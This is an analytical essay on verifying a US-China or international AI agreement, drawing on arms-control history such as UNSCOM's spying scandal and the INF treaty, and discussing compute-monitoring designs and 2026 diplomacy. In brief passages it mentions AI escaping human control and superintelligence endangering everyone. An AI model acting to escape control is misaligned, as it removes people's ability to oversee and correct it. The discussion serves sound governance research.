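[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one round, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, which is also the most a cheater could lose. G is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt.

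Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. The monitor must detect at least a third of attempts if each has a 10% chance of succeeding in each round, and at least 87.5% if that chance is 20%.

The second condition limits how much the monitor may learn. More access raises what the monitor could gain from a war or an arms race. The deal holds only if this gain, plus what the other state could get by shutting the monitor out and arming, is no more than the total value the two have to divide. If access reaches that limit at a detection rate of 60%, the two states in the example can make a deal in the first case but not in the second. AI would often resemble the second case, because a developer with installed chips can finish a large run in days.

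The treaties that limited large warships between the world wars fit the model well. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies and newspapers could count them and nobody needed inspectors. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors, because factories could quickly switch from civilian to military planes. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the minister in charge of the navy described its depleted military stocks.

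Negotiators can sometimes limit what inspections reveal. In the early 1980s Washington proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere and at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 INF treaty had narrower inspections. One problem was that the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. Coe and Vaynman write that the Americans devised a sensor for the factory exit that could detect whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

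The arms races in the case studies account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but how much of that spending this trade-off caused is unknown. The evidence about motives is uneven. British cabinet papers and captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings are fairly direct, while records of internal Soviet discussions are harder to obtain.

### Better analysis finds more secrets

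*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs, so that each had some warning of the other's progress. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask about chip numbers, network links and the workload. The monitor could then work out how fast a state can assemble computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

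Daley places AI data centres between missile silos, which are easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, and biological plants, where inspectors may come across unrelated trade secrets. The comparison draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023).

AI software would help the agency detect cheating, but it would also help a rival draw conclusions from reports that look harmless. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s reports only the share of its chips that are busy with training each week. If the share rises from 30% to 80% for four weeks, the extra 50,000 chips could have done about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. A rival would know roughly how large the new model was and when its training ended, and could refine the estimate with job advertisements and power data. The company would also have to consider what future software might extract from the same records.

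Daley expects a vicious circle. A state that fears such conclusions provides less data, which makes its rival less certain and more insistent on access, and this increases the first state's fear. He concludes that better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach. Coe and Vaynman are more optimistic about technology because satellites let states check some promises without entering each other's territory. Both views can be right. Better analysis of satellite images requires no new access, but the images show little about what chips are computing, so an AI agency would depend more on the kind of data that worries Daley.

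### What a state would put at risk

The most valuable secrets are a model's parameters and the methods used to train it. Stealing a large model means copying about a terabyte of data, and staff at the site can watch for a transfer that size. A training method might fit on one page, and an inspector who has read the code can't be made to forget it. MIRI's draft agreement gives inspectors supervised access to code and data before a training run, so methods would be more exposed than parameters.

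Commercial secrets include customers' names, launch dates and how efficiently a company uses its chips. An agency would probably recruit many of its experts from AI companies, and some would later work for competitors of the firms they had inspected. Military secrets are harder to separate, because a single cluster may run a chatbot and process data for an intelligence service on the same day.

The last risk is physical attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that the attacks interrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the Bahrain centre because it supported American military and intelligence operations. About a month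 later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets.

Iran found these data centres without any agency's help. Brookings describes data centres as costly to conceal, and Epoch AI's public database already lists many of the largest. An attacker would learn more from a declaration about a site's layout than about its location. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, so the agency should guard site plans more closely than locations. Small or unusual sites are an exception, because a rival might learn that they exist only from a declaration.

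Overseas data centres complicate this further. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build very large ones in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings warns that a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data. An international agreement could strengthen those powers. If the host had to make the declaration, it would first have to collect the American operator's secrets.

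Nuclear inspectors already face suspicion that their work leads to attacks. In Gevorgyan's interview, Tariq Rauf denies that IAEA reports were the basis for the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026. The dates support him on the 2026 attack. The IAEA issued the relevant report on 28 February, and the Modern War Institute places the attack in February, so the attack came no later than the day of the report. Even so, a government that fears an attack may be reluctant to give inspectors precise information about anything.

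### How UNSCOM became a cover for spying

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. UNSCOM relied on national governments, which lent it most of its staff, continued to pay them, and supplied equipment and the technicians to run it.

UNSCOM's video cameras eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in them that could intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders.

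These messages concerned ordinary troops and were of little use to weapons inspectors. An American official told Gellman that Washington wanted access to Iraqi military communications without relying on a multinational body. The CIA reportedly told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, so that headquarters staff would not interfere, but nobody told its Swedish chairman, Rolf Ekéus. Gellman relied on classified documents and anonymous officials. Ekéus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have noticed the antennas. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it.

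If Gellman is right, the operation was not very secret. UNSCOM staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio traffic when American spy planes flew over. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and reported them to Tehran. The British intercepted his message and asked the Americans for an explanation, which they apparently never received.

UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate operation, in which scanners picked up the radio messages of Iraqis who were hiding evidence from inspectors. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* relays a report that one American device sent its recordings to the US National Security Agency, which passed only some of them back to UNSCOM. The people hiding the evidence also belonged to Saddam's inner circle, so the recordings were useful for more than finding weapons. The Arms Control Association cites newspaper reports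 that the recordings helped Washington choose targets for its December 1998 bombing of Iraq. For an AI agency, this approved operation may be the more important warning, because a search for hidden antennas would not have prevented it.

Iraq never let UNSCOM's inspectors back in after the bombing. Most of the spying stories appeared a few weeks later, when inspections had already ended, and made them harder to restart. *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the UN Secretary-General found the evidence of UNSCOM's involvement in spying convincing. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* (Springer) reports that a panel advised the Security Council in March 1999 to use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. In December the Council replaced UNSCOM, which the British Iraq Inquiry linked to the allegations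 of bias and spying.

The spying may also have kept Washington from getting the information it most wanted. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office that concealed the weapons programmes ran his bodyguard. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he still had weapons, and in 2003 they went to war over it.

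### What UNMOVIC changed

The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM. Its organisational plan (United Nations, 2000) made most of the staff UN employees, who could not take instructions from any government. Experts on a government's payroll could join only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Governments could pass intelligence only to the chairman or to one small office, which would assess it and share sensitive material only with people the chairman named.

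The flow of intelligence also had to be "one-way only". Rice (2000), in *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan*, connects this rule with the allegations against UNSCOM. Some information could still get out, because the plan let staff tell intelligence services what would interest UNMOVIC. A service that is asked about a particular building learns that the inspectors suspect it.

Independence also had drawbacks. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, and the rest had to compete for the new jobs, so UNMOVIC risked losing people who knew Iraq well. It could afford to pay its own staff because its budget came from Iraqi oil sales, which an AI agency wouldn't have. UNMOVIC's inspectors worked in Iraq for less than four months before the 2003 invasion, too short a time to show whether the rules would have held.

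### Protections and their costs

An agency could reduce the risk of leaks by collecting less. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the agency separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected state check what the agency recorded, kept and disclosed. He would also limit how long the agency keeps data. But if an informant reveals in June that a site trained a forbidden model in January, the agency will want January's logs. The company running the site could keep the logs in sealed storage while the agency held only a short digital fingerprint of them, which would no longer match if anyone altered the logs.

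States could also protect their secrets by keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, as Harack and colleagues recommend. Inspectors would then see less that is unrelated to their work, but a government that now runs military and commercial jobs on the same chips would have to pay for two separate sets.

Another option is to report only totals, but these can still reveal individual companies' figures. If a country has two large AI companies and publishes a total of 300,000 chips, the one that owns 180,000 can work out that its rival has about 120,000. Totals are also weak evidence. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that figures such as a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, are too coarse to rule out covert development.

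The agency could let each division see only the information it needs. UNMOVIC's database had such a rule. But the agency might then fail to connect related evidence, for instance when one analyst has a tip about a building and another knows that 10,000 chips are missing nearby. Secrecy between colleagues can also protect a spy. An internal auditor who could see everything would reduce both problems, but would be an obvious recruitment target for foreign intelligence services.

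During inspections, the host could use managed access, which means negotiating what the team may see and offering another way to answer its questions when access is refused. In February 1998 Iraq agreed to open eight presidential sites to inspectors if diplomats accompanied them. A data centre could similarly cover its customers' screens but let inspectors read serial numbers and measure the power going to each rack. Negotiation takes time, though, and 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in only three days.

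Penalties for staff are easy to introduce and probably necessary. UNMOVIC's plan required strict confidentiality but listed no punishments for breaking it. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the head of the OPCW must discipline staff who reveal secrets and can lift their legal immunity in serious cases. Such penalties might deter an employee who wants to sell a training method, but would hardly deter one whose own government had sent him to spy and would protect him afterwards. Harsh penalties could also discourage staff from reporting misconduct within the agency.

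The most ambitious protection is a computing check that reveals only whether a state has complied. Harack and colleagues think that states could verify rules about data-centre computations within a few years if they made a serious effort, but not today. One of their schemes would put special-purpose devices in data centres and send the sensitive checks to another data centre that both sides had verified. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published on MIRI's website, describes how a similar system might work:

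1. Devices on the network cables record the data passing between the chips.
2. The system stores a digital fingerprint of each record, so the operator can't change it later.
3. The verifiers pick some of the records at random.
4. Computers with no outside connection rerun those pieces of work and compare the results.
5. A gate controls what information leaves the room, which could be a single yes or no.

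Existing hardware can do only part of this. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that current chips can prove which code they are running and keep the data encrypted. But users have to trust the chip's maker, which would be a problem for China if the maker were Nvidia. The protection is also usually unsuitable for training the largest models.

Even a perfect check that reveals only a yes or no leaks some information. If the agency may ask whether a run exceeded any size it chooses, each answer can halve the remaining range, so ten answers can narrow it about a thousandfold. States would therefore need to agree on the questions in advance. A bare yes or no is also a poor basis for an accusation, because the accused state can't see what it has to explain and other governments can't judge the evidence.

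### Sharing everything with Washington and Beijing

The November draft by Scher and colleagues requires its technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates. The table shows how much information each protection would still withhold from those two governments.

| Protection | Effect under the November draft |
|---|---|
| Collecting less | Still works, since the body would have nothing to pass on |
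| Totals only | Works if companies or states add up the figures before reporting |
| Access limits by division | No effect on the two powers, though they would reduce leaks to others |
| Managed access | Works for what inspectors never see, but both powers receive whatever they record |
| Staff penalties | Little effect, because giving the data to both capitals would be part of the job |
| Yes-or-no checks | Still work if only the answer leaves the sealed room |

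A state would therefore have to protect its secrets before they reached the technical body. UNSCOM's history is still an argument for the clause, because one government secretly took information that the others did not get. If Washington and Beijing both receive everything openly, each has less reason to plant agents in the technical body. The exchange would be unequal, though, since whichever country had the better training methods would give away more.

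The clause is much harder to justify when it is applied to other countries. If a French company declared a training run, the details would go to the two governments whose companies are its strongest competitors, and France would have no right to the same details about those companies' runs. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could avoid the trade-off between reassurance and exposure by revealing only whether a state is complying. The technical body could not do this for France, because the two governments would see the details as well.

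A better clause would keep the full exchange for the two powers' own programmes. For everyone else's, the body would share its conclusions, and would share the underlying evidence only if it found a violation. MIRI's September draft has a similar rule for declared training runs. China might then worry that an American project was hidden in Britain, and the United States might worry about a Chinese one in Pakistan. Letting each power put an inspector on the teams that visit these other countries would ease some of that worry without giving either government every company's files.

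## Why states would or would not take part

Nobody can force the United States or China to join such an agency. Each would join only if it expected the value of what it learned about the other to outweigh the harm of what it revealed about itself, including secrets unrelated to the agreement. That judgement depends largely on how each government thinks the AI race will end.

### Exchanging warnings

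Daley's hypothetical agreement between Washington and Beijing would let each side train models of any size, provided it declared any training run above a set size beforehand and let monitors follow it. Daley calls this weaker than a limit on capabilities, but still useful.

Both sides could gain from taking part because surprises are damaging. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model far better than its predecessors at finding software flaws. If Washington had known two months earlier that a very large training run was under way, it could have spent that time repairing its most important systems. Without a warning, it might rush an untested American model into service or take over private data centres. Reliable declarations would also help when nothing alarming was happening, because a government could ignore more of the rumours about secret projects.

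The bargain fails, in Daley's account, if a large enough lead would give one side a lasting and decisive advantage. Warning the other side would then weaken that advantage, so the leader would have no reason to take part, however much the follower wanted to. A simple inequality expresses the leader's choice. It should join if:

value of being warned > fall in its chance of a lasting lead × value of a lasting lead

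Suppose the leading state values receiving warnings at 10 and a lasting lead at 500. It should join only if giving warnings would reduce its chance of a lasting lead by less than two percentage points. If it expects a reduction of five points, it would lose 25 and gain only 10, so it should refuse. If it thinks rivals would soon catch up anyway, and so values the lead at only 100, the same reduction would mean a loss of 5, and it should join. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a government could refuse to join even if it thinks secrecy would only slightly raise its chance of a lasting lead.

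American officials often talk as if they expect to win the AI race. A speaker presenting Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains, said at the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, that winning required "a comprehensive victory" in innovation, market share and supply chains. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in building its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

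Others think the race is closer. InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who think the two countries are moving towards parity and that China could lead in large language models by 2030. An American official who believed those analysts would have much more reason to exchange warnings than one who agreed with Bessent.

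*Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks this would help China catch up. That objection applies less to an exchange of warnings, which would not slow development. Washington would also learn about Chinese AI from the exchange. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials value safety talks for the insight they give into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read such reports too, and may share less as a result.

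### If every state feared the same outcome

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, by contrast, holds that a single superintelligence built with present methods would endanger everyone, including the country that built it. On that view, a lasting lead would harm the state that held it, and the state would lose nothing by giving it up. Each state would want to watch the others, which is partly why the MIRI drafts rely heavily on national intelligence services.

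Even so, the team expects many states to hesitate to take part. Monitoring is expensive, especially for small countries with little intelligence infrastructure. Companies that obey the rules might lose business to foreign competitors that don't, and would lobby their governments to stay out. Researchers might move to countries outside the agreement. A state that thought it could build superintelligence before anyone stopped it might rush to do so, and others might then abandon the agreement to catch up.

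The proposed remedy combines rewards and penalties. Members would get access to shared computing clusters for beneficial uses, and richer members would help poorer ones with costs and technical advice. Countries that did not join would lose access to advanced chips and face bans on exporting their AI services to members. If a non-member moved towards superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and finally to seizing or disabling its hardware.

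Leaving the agreement would also be difficult. A departing state would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and members could still act against it afterwards if it raced for superintelligence. These terms make the agreement more stable once states have joined, but they make joining a much bigger decision, because a government unsure about MIRI's premise could not easily change its mind later.

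The case for taking part therefore depends mostly on the premise that superintelligence would kill everyone, and governments with leading AI companies do not behave as if they accept it. States could still cooperate because of more modest fears. Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, points out that people generally don't want AI to escape control or to make biological weapons easy to build. He suggests auditing everyone with a very large amount of computing power against a minimum set of safety and security standards. Each government would then know that its rivals were at least taking basic precautions, and would be under less pressure to drop its own.

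### Three inspections or seven

Even states that want an agreement have to decide how much doubt about compliance they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have to visit the site. Inspections also created opportunities for spying.

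Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. A calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose 100 tremors a year look suspicious, and inspectors choose at random which ones to visit.

| Secret tests among the 100 tremors | Chance of catching at least one with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
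|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 14% | 31% |

Real inspectors would do better than this because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. Scientists can calculate the percentages, but a government has to judge whether 14% is enough to deter a cheat, or whether 31% is worth four more visits by foreign inspectors. An American president also had to consider the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority.

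The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, so a compromise of five might not have been enough. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, and both countries carried out hundreds more of them over the following decades.

With undeclared chips in one of 500 possible buildings in a country, the 20 inspections a year in MIRI's drafts would have a 4% chance of finding them each year if inspectors chose buildings at random. Chip records and tips would improve those odds, but negotiators would still have to decide whether they were good enough. Governments might instead settle for an agreement covering only what satellites can see, such as the construction of large data centres, and leave out what the chips are computing.

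### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Daley draws methods from nuclear arms control but warns that the strategic situation may be quite different. Several of the differences make consent harder to get.

Private companies own most of the chips and models, and they can use lobbying or lawsuits to oppose a law that opens their data centres to inspectors. Daley's agreement would bind laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters through national law. The companies would bear much of the cost, though everyone would benefit from a lower risk of international crisis.

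AI has civilian uses almost everywhere, so inspections could disrupt the wider economy in a way that missile inspections at a limited number of military sites did not. The chips in a large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and shops, and an inspection that interrupted service would affect people with no connection to the dispute. Countries with no interest in building the most advanced models would still care about the inspection rules, because their businesses rent the same machines.

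Some arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow also rested partly on rough equality. New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, enough for either to destroy the other. There is no such balance in AI. If two countries accepted the same limit on computing power, the one with more chips would give up more. If the limits were proportional to what each already had, the weaker country would stay permanently behind. An exchange of warnings avoids this dispute because it sets no limits, although the leading country's declarations would be more informative than the other's.

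Finally, models can be copied. Deleting one in front of inspectors proves less than dismantling a missile, because the country may have kept a copy. A state that kept its promises would also have to worry that another state, which had promised nothing, might steal its models.

Brundage thinks the supply chain for computing is much simpler to monitor than the nuclear one, because there is only one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that TSMC makes nearly all the processors in only a couple of plants, and that three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, dominate the market for the fast memory those processors need. A handful of governments could therefore start a register of new chips without waiting for 190 states to agree.

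However, almost all of these companies are based in the United States or in places that work closely with it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, AsiaOne reports. Beijing could reasonably suspect that Washington would use a global chip register to enforce these restrictions. The restrictions give China another reason to build its own supply chain, and the more it succeeds, the less an agency could learn from TSMC and ASML.

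### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes mismatched delegations, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. A summit in Beijing followed in May 2026, and in September the two governments held their first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That weekend Bessent proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He told reporters that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important.

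President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese announcement beside the American one, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two texts are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese one uses "AI". President Trump prefers the term "SI" for all AI, so it doesn't mean that Washington has adopted MIRI's concerns.

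The channel is much more limited than Daley's bargain. It isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack (cited in EconoTimes, 2026).

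Even with clear criteria, the channel would cover only incidents, so neither side would have to mention a very large training run that went smoothly. The sender also decides what to report, and the receiver has no right to ask for more. As a modest next step, each side could use the same channel to announce its largest training runs a few weeks ahead. Nobody could check these announcements at first, but satellite images and later model releases would reveal some of the false ones.

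The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. An outsider would find this very hard to verify, because the same software can recommend a target or select it. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. The dialogue's next session was due in November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

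### Bodies that could collect the information

Governments could give the job to a new body or expand an existing one. No existing body can make a state disclose a training run.

| Body | Status in December 2026 | What it can ask for today | Major power left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Chinese secretariat | Proposal | Nothing | None, but all other states are outside |
| IAEA-style agency for AI | Proposal | Nothing | Depends on who joins |
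| Pax Silica, an allies-only group | Active | Supply-chain information that members choose to share | China |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Active | Existing research | None, but governments have no seats |
| Network of national AI institutes | Active | Test methods and results that members choose to share | China |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founded in July 2026 | No publicly reported right to demand information | United States |

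Daley's secretariat would be the narrowest. The United States and China would govern it jointly, and it would receive only specified records of chip use, which companies would have to keep in a form that reveals tampering. It would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for managed access if the two did not match. It would need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. Such a small body could start quickly, but a single quarrel between its two members could stop its work.

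An IAEA-style agency would include more states and could have its own inspectors, but it would need a treaty. Governments couldn't simply give the work to the IAEA. Article XII of its statute gives inspectors access to places, data and people connected with safeguarded nuclear material and equipment, which doesn't include AI chips. Trump's opposition to global rules also makes American support unlikely for now.

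Pax Silica already includes several of the countries that matter most for chips. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and notes criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States. Its founding declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, commits members to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". These are aims for an economic partnership and don't give anyone the right to inspect a data centre.

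In November 2026 some of the members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) cites the Financial Times' count of nine governments, and InternetUA lists the United States' eight partners as Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. But Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) and Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) both count ten signatories.

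The signatories agreed to identify sensitive technologies and infrastructure that China might interfere with, and to coordinate their protection. According to InternetUA, the US official responsible, Jacob Helberg, said this would also make it easier to share information about weak points in supply chains. Radar Digital reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were due to sign a week later. Once the Netherlands, home of ASML, had signed, the group could begin the supply side of a chip register by asking manufacturers where their products went. It would learn little about the chips that China makes for itself, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept its findings as neutral.

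The UN's scientific panel has a better claim to neutrality. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The resolution limits their work to non-military AI. They assess existing research and write a yearly report that does not prescribe policy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) discusses the panel's first report and the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. The panel could advise an agency on which abilities are dangerous or how fast algorithms are improving, but it has no right to see a company's logs. The United States opposed the appointment of the panel's members, so it might resist giving the panel more power.

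The network of national AI institutes has more hands-on expertise. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Commission, launched it in November 2024, and it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They cooperate on research and on methods for testing models, and they run joint tests. Participation is voluntary, and an institute can share only what its own government and the companies it works with allow. The network would be a good place to develop the standard tests an agency needs, although China would want a say in them.

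The newest body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, is based in China. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries, including China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela, signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The organisation's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance in AI, and the article mentions no inspections or duty to report. If the organisation later gathered information, it might persuade countries that distrust Washington to take part, but, like Pax Silica, it would be missing the other side's largest programme.

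A US-Chinese secretariat seems the most practical first step, since the two governments already have a channel and can expand it without anyone else's permission. Meanwhile, Pax Silica and the organisation in Shanghai could each keep chip records for their own members. If both used the same format, a future agency could compare exports recorded by one with imports recorded by the other.

### Trusted findings did not stop the bombs

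A state might join an agency in the hope that reliable facts would prevent a war. Brundage, writing about Iran during the bombing, doubts that facts are enough. He thinks an "IAEA for AI" would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for caring only about the truth. In his view, the real IAEA largely had comparable access and such a reputation, and hardly anyone doubted its main conclusions about Iran, yet the bombing still happened. Russia's complaints about intelligence-driven safeguards suggest that he slightly overstates how much the IAEA was trusted, but the attacks did not result from a dispute about how much uranium Iran had enriched.

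Some of the remaining disagreement concerned things inspectors could not easily see. The United States and Israel apparently differed on whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Brundage calls this a "last mile" problem and expects AI to have its own versions. An agency might track the world's ten largest data centres but not the top thousand. It might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

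The speed at which AI could change makes this worse. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that governments would have time to negotiate if it started working towards one. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours or even seconds, though he acknowledges the most dangerous ones might take months.

He also thinks it plausible that the deal would have averted the crisis had it survived. The IAEA kept reporting after the United States withdrew in 2018, but the two sides no longer had an agreement on how to respond to its reports. Daley's agreement would settle part of this in advance by defining a serious breach and its consequences. If both powers had agreed, for example, that an undeclared training run would lead to a suspension of chip sales until inspectors had visited, a government told of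 one would have a response ready other than attacking the data centre.
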